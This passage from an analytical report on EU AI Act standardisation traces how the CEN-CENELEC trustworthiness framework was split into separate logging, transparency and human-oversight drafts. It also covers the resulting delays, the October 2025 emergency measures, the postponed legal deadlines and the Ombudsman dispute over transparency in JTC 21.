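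ISO/IEC 24970 defines terms for the transfer of control between a person and a system, and its human-oversight triggers could record an intervention. But if nobody intervened, the log might not show whether anyone had the authority and enough time to stop the decision. A provider could address this by recording who was on duty, what powers they had and how long the system waited before acting.

The argument is persuasive for questions about particular events, but Janssen excludes fairness and discrimination, which depend on patterns across many cases. He has not yet reported results from his planned experiment, in which three panels of experts would try to answer the same questions, one using a plain action log, one using a log with added links between events, and one using a log with both links and legal categories. If the panel with the plain log did as well as the panel with the fullest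 one, his criterion would be wrong or trivial for those cases.

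## The split into three drafts and the delays

The link between logs and human oversight was easier to see when a single European draft covered both. CEN and CENELEC have since divided the work several times, and the logging part reached enquiry more than a year late. The EU postponed the logging duty because this and other AI standards were late.

### From one framework to three parts

The project started as one standard titled "AI trustworthiness framework", and DIN's entry for the CEN project gives 20 March 2024 as the start date. StandICT's *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard* describes the framework as an entry point to more detailed standards on seven subjects, including accuracy, cybersecurity, human oversight and logging. One aim was to clarify who has to meet which requirement, and at what point in a system's life cycle. A contributor to the text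 reports in StandICT's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024) that a working draft went to national experts on 12 November 2024, with comments due by 10 December.

The framework then became two parts. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229* (2025), a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards institute, lists logging, transparency and human oversight as the subjects of Part 1. Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness, and DIN dates the start of its CEN project to 15 May 2025. As late as February 2026, VDE still said that Part 1 would cover all three original subjects.

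A third part followed within weeks. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) registered it on 11 March 2026, and ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026) gives its scope as both transparency and human oversight. Transparency then became a separate part too, and DIN's project for a CEN draft on human oversight alone began on 29 May 2026, the day after the logging enquiry opened.

| Period | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
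|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | One undivided framework | – | – |
| May 2025 to early 2026 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Accuracy and robustness | – |
| March 2026 | Probably logging only | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency and human oversight |
| Since about late May 2026 | Logging | Transparency | Human oversight |

It is unclear what number accuracy and robustness will now appear under. The Serbian entry for that CEN draft still listed it as Part 2 when it recorded a new stage on 5 May 2026.

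The logging draft took over the original framework's project number, and DIN's page for the CEN project still shows the old description, which does not mention logging. The draft has a few errors that may date from the reorganisation. The page headers in the CEN text read "prEN 18226-1", and one cross-reference for the term "AI system" points to the definition of a biometric probe.

These entries give no reason for the splits. One possible cause is a February 2025 review in which about a dozen officials checked every draft standard for the AI Act. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the main problems concerned the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The division into two parts came around that time, though the Commission did not single out the trustworthiness framework. The later split also means that a part can go to enquiry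 once it is ready, without waiting for the others.

### How transparency and human oversight depend on logs

Part 2 supports Article 13, which requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output and use it properly. CEN says the draft covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on transparency, but the StandICT.eu entry gives no stage or date. Its clearest connection with logging is the instructions for use, which must cover the logs where relevant. Part 1 also has a clause on those instructions, so the two drafts need to agree. Otherwise, a bank could have to work from two different descriptions of its credit-scoring logs.

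Part 3 supports Article 14, which requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. It went to enquiry in the summer. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) dates the British version to 30 July, and DIN published the CEN text in Germany on 7 August, with comments open until 7 October.

The contents page of the CEN draft divides oversight measures into three categories, which would probably rely on logs to different degrees:

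- Retrospective review happens after the system has acted. If a bank's staff check a sample of last month's loan refusals, the log is their main evidence.
- Alert-triggered intervention needs the system to detect an event and notify somebody. Exam-scoring software could send unreadable scripts to a teacher, and the log would show whether the alert went out and what the teacher did.
- Continuous monitoring takes place live, as when a surgeon watches a robot. The surgeon does not need the log during the operation, but an investigator may need it afterwards.

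Other clauses in Part 3 cover ways for a person to disregard, override or reverse an output or bring the system to a safe state, and the time available to react. To check whether a traffic controller had long enough to override a signal, an investigator would need precise times for both the warning and the response. ISO/IEC 24970, the technical logging standard, only recommends timestamps in its general requirements, so Part 3 might create a need for precise times that logs following that standard are not guaranteed to include.

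The draft also covers testing for automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. A provider of recruitment software could insert deliberately wrong rankings in a trial and use the logs to count how many the recruiters corrected.

For remote biometric identification, Part 3 has clauses on preventing unreviewed results from leaving the system and on keeping the human reviewers independent of each other. Part 1 covers recording who the reviewers were. A police force would need both parts, because a log naming two reviewers does not show that the second reached a conclusion independently.

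### Missed deadlines

The Commission first requested AI standards before the AI Act was final. The original deadline was April 2025, less than two years after the request, according to JTC 21's timeline in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides shown to national officials in September 2025.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | First standardisation request, with an April 2025 deadline |
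| 12 February 2025 | Due date in CEN's catalogue for the logging enquiry |
| June 2025 | Second request, M/613, with an August 2026 deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures |
| 28 May 2026 | Logging enquiry opens |
| 20 August 2026 | Logging enquiry closes |
| February 2027 | M/613 expires |
| 30 May 2027 | Forecast publication of the logging standard |
| 2 December 2027 | Logging duty applies to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
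| August 2028 | Logging duty applies to high-risk AI in regulated products |

The enquiry opened 470 days after its due date. Publication on the forecast date would come about nine months after the M/613 deadline and three months after the request expires. The Commission may therefore have to extend or replace M/613, as it replaced the 2023 request. The forecast, taken from a June 2026 copy of the catalogue entry, predates the end of the enquiry, so it does not reflect how the national bodies voted or how many changes they asked for.

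JTC 21 told the officials that the work was delayed because the standards are complex and the first of their kind, consensus among many interests takes time, and many of the experts who joined were new to writing standards. The committee also could not use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management systems, as the basis for the quality management standard. The European Commission examined that option and rejected it because ISO/IEC 42001's concept of risk and overall objective differed from those of the Act.

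The original deadline was also ambitious for a European standard. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), European standards take six years on average, and the Commission wants to cut that to four. A logging standard published in May 2027 would arrive four years after the first request, which is about the Commission's new goal but roughly twice the time it originally allowed for this standard.

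### The October 2025 emergency measures

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and agreed on an exceptional package of measures meant to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes.

The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the work. This group would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". The announcement does not name the six, so it is unclear whether the trustworthiness framework was among them.

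The boards also shortened the process after the enquiry. If the national bodies approve a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC can skip the Formal Vote and publish it. JTC 21 then leaves comments from the enquiry for the next version, which it starts to prepare immediately after publication.

CEN-CENELEC defended the package as a temporary response to urgent demand. It said the boards had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests in European standardisation. The working groups would still see each draft before the enquiry, and the enquiry would remain open to everyone through the national bodies.

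The case is reasonable, but the measures reduce the influence of people outside the drafting group. A working group that receives a nearly finished text has less chance to change the text's approach than one that writes it. Outsiders lose more influence if the standard is published without a Formal Vote, because then even a comment that everyone accepts does not improve the first edition.

For example, a national body might have pointed out in the summer of 2026 that clause 5.2 of the logging draft leaves unclear whether logging must start during development, or that Table 1 depends on the undefined word "irreversible". On the fast route, providers would have to build their systems before either point was clarified, and perhaps rebuild them when the second edition came out. The Commission could still refuse to cite the first edition, but that would take more time than the fast route had saved.

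CEN does not seem to be relying on the fast route for the logging standard. The forecast publication date is more than nine months after the end of the enquiry, which should leave time for revisions and a second vote. EN 18286, which entered its enquiry two weeks after the boards' decision, also went through a Formal Vote, yet it was adopted only about eight and a half months after its enquiry began.

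Even so, if the forecast holds, the logging standard will miss the boards' own target by at least five months.

### How the late standards moved the law

The Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply to recruitment, credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III from August 2026. JTC 21's slides in the Council of the EU document projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of that year. Many providers would therefore have had to comply before they could see a finished standard or use one to gain the presumption of conformity.

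The European Commission could have filled the gap with common specifications, which are technical rules it writes itself for use when standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any at that stage, though it might issue guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards proved deficient. Common specifications would have given providers definite rules to follow, but the Commission would have had to develop them while JTC 21 was working on the same subjects.

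Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, were postponed to August 2028. The transparency duties in Article 50, which include telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, were not postponed and have applied since 2 August 2026. They are separate from the Article 13 duties that Part 2 of the framework covers.

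If CEN publishes the logging standard on 30 May 2027, providers of Annex III systems will have 186 days, or about six months, before the duty applies. Makers of regulated products will have about 14 months.

The presumption of conformity will come later, because the Commission must first review the standard and cite it. EN 18286 took 94 days from adoption to legal effect. At the same speed, the logging standard would take legal effect at the beginning of September 2027, three months before the December deadline. If Part 3, the human oversight standard, stays two months behind Part 1, it will take legal effect only about a month before the deadline.

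A month is very little time to redesign a product, so providers will probably work from the drafts and correct their systems later. Some kinds of logging are easier to correct than others. A supplier of CV-sorting software can rename a log field in an afternoon, but it may need to change the whole system to record the output of every processing stage.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". She mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU gave itself more time without fixing this. She has a point about logging, since the text of Article 12 is unchanged. But the extra time does address the lack of standards, provided that the standards arrive.

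The new dates leave little margin for further delay. If publication of the logging standard were delayed by just over six months, it would miss the date for Annex III systems. If it were delayed by another 470 days, the standard would appear in September 2028, after the duty had started to apply to both groups.

The Commission proposed wider reforms in October 2026. According to The Brussels Times, they would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests, clarify when it can use common specifications, and let companies use interim results to support their claims of conformity. The last change could help a provider that has built its logging to a stable draft. However, the reforms are only a proposal, so it would be risky to plan on their being in force by December 2027.

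### The dispute over access

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the AI standards were being written. According to the European Commission's summary of the complaint, the group wanted the affiliations of JTC 21's experts made public, along with the committee's minutes and working documents, and wanted consultants to have to disclose their clients. It also argued that a few large companies dominated the work.

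Its legal argument rests on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to such standards. The group concluded that the process of writing them should be open too.

The Commission disagreed, arguing that the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts, which have no legal effect, or the committee's agendas and minutes. It added that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards. DIN charges a total of €195.70 for the logging and human oversight drafts, not including the other standards they refer to.

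The Commission also opposed holding JTC 21 to the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude companies that make AI systems and know how they work. This is a strong reason to let the companies take part, but it doesn't justify keeping their identities from the public.

On the balance of interests, the Commission cited a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This partly answers the charge of domination, but outsiders can't check the figures because the results are on an internal platform that requires a login. The "independents" could also include consultants with industry clients.

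In an annex to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC pointed to their public enquiries and to extra efforts such as a website for JTC 21. They also mentioned the inclusiveness newsletter that the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates, which had about 500 subscribers. Issues such as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) give the dates of upcoming committee meetings but do not replace the minutes.

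Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not satisfied at first. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to establish whether the Commission could legally require more openness.

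The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026 was milder than the request for more transparency that she publicised two days later. She found no maladministration, according to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She also suggested ways to encourage the standards bodies to open up their procedures.

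Openness matters most for prEN 18229-1 after the enquiry, when JTC 21 decides which comments to accept. If the final text drops the suggestion that logging starts during development and the minutes stay closed, providers will not know whether the committee thought it unlawful, too expensive or merely badly worded. National governments and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard once the Commission has cited it, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. But providers may already have built their products around the standard by then.
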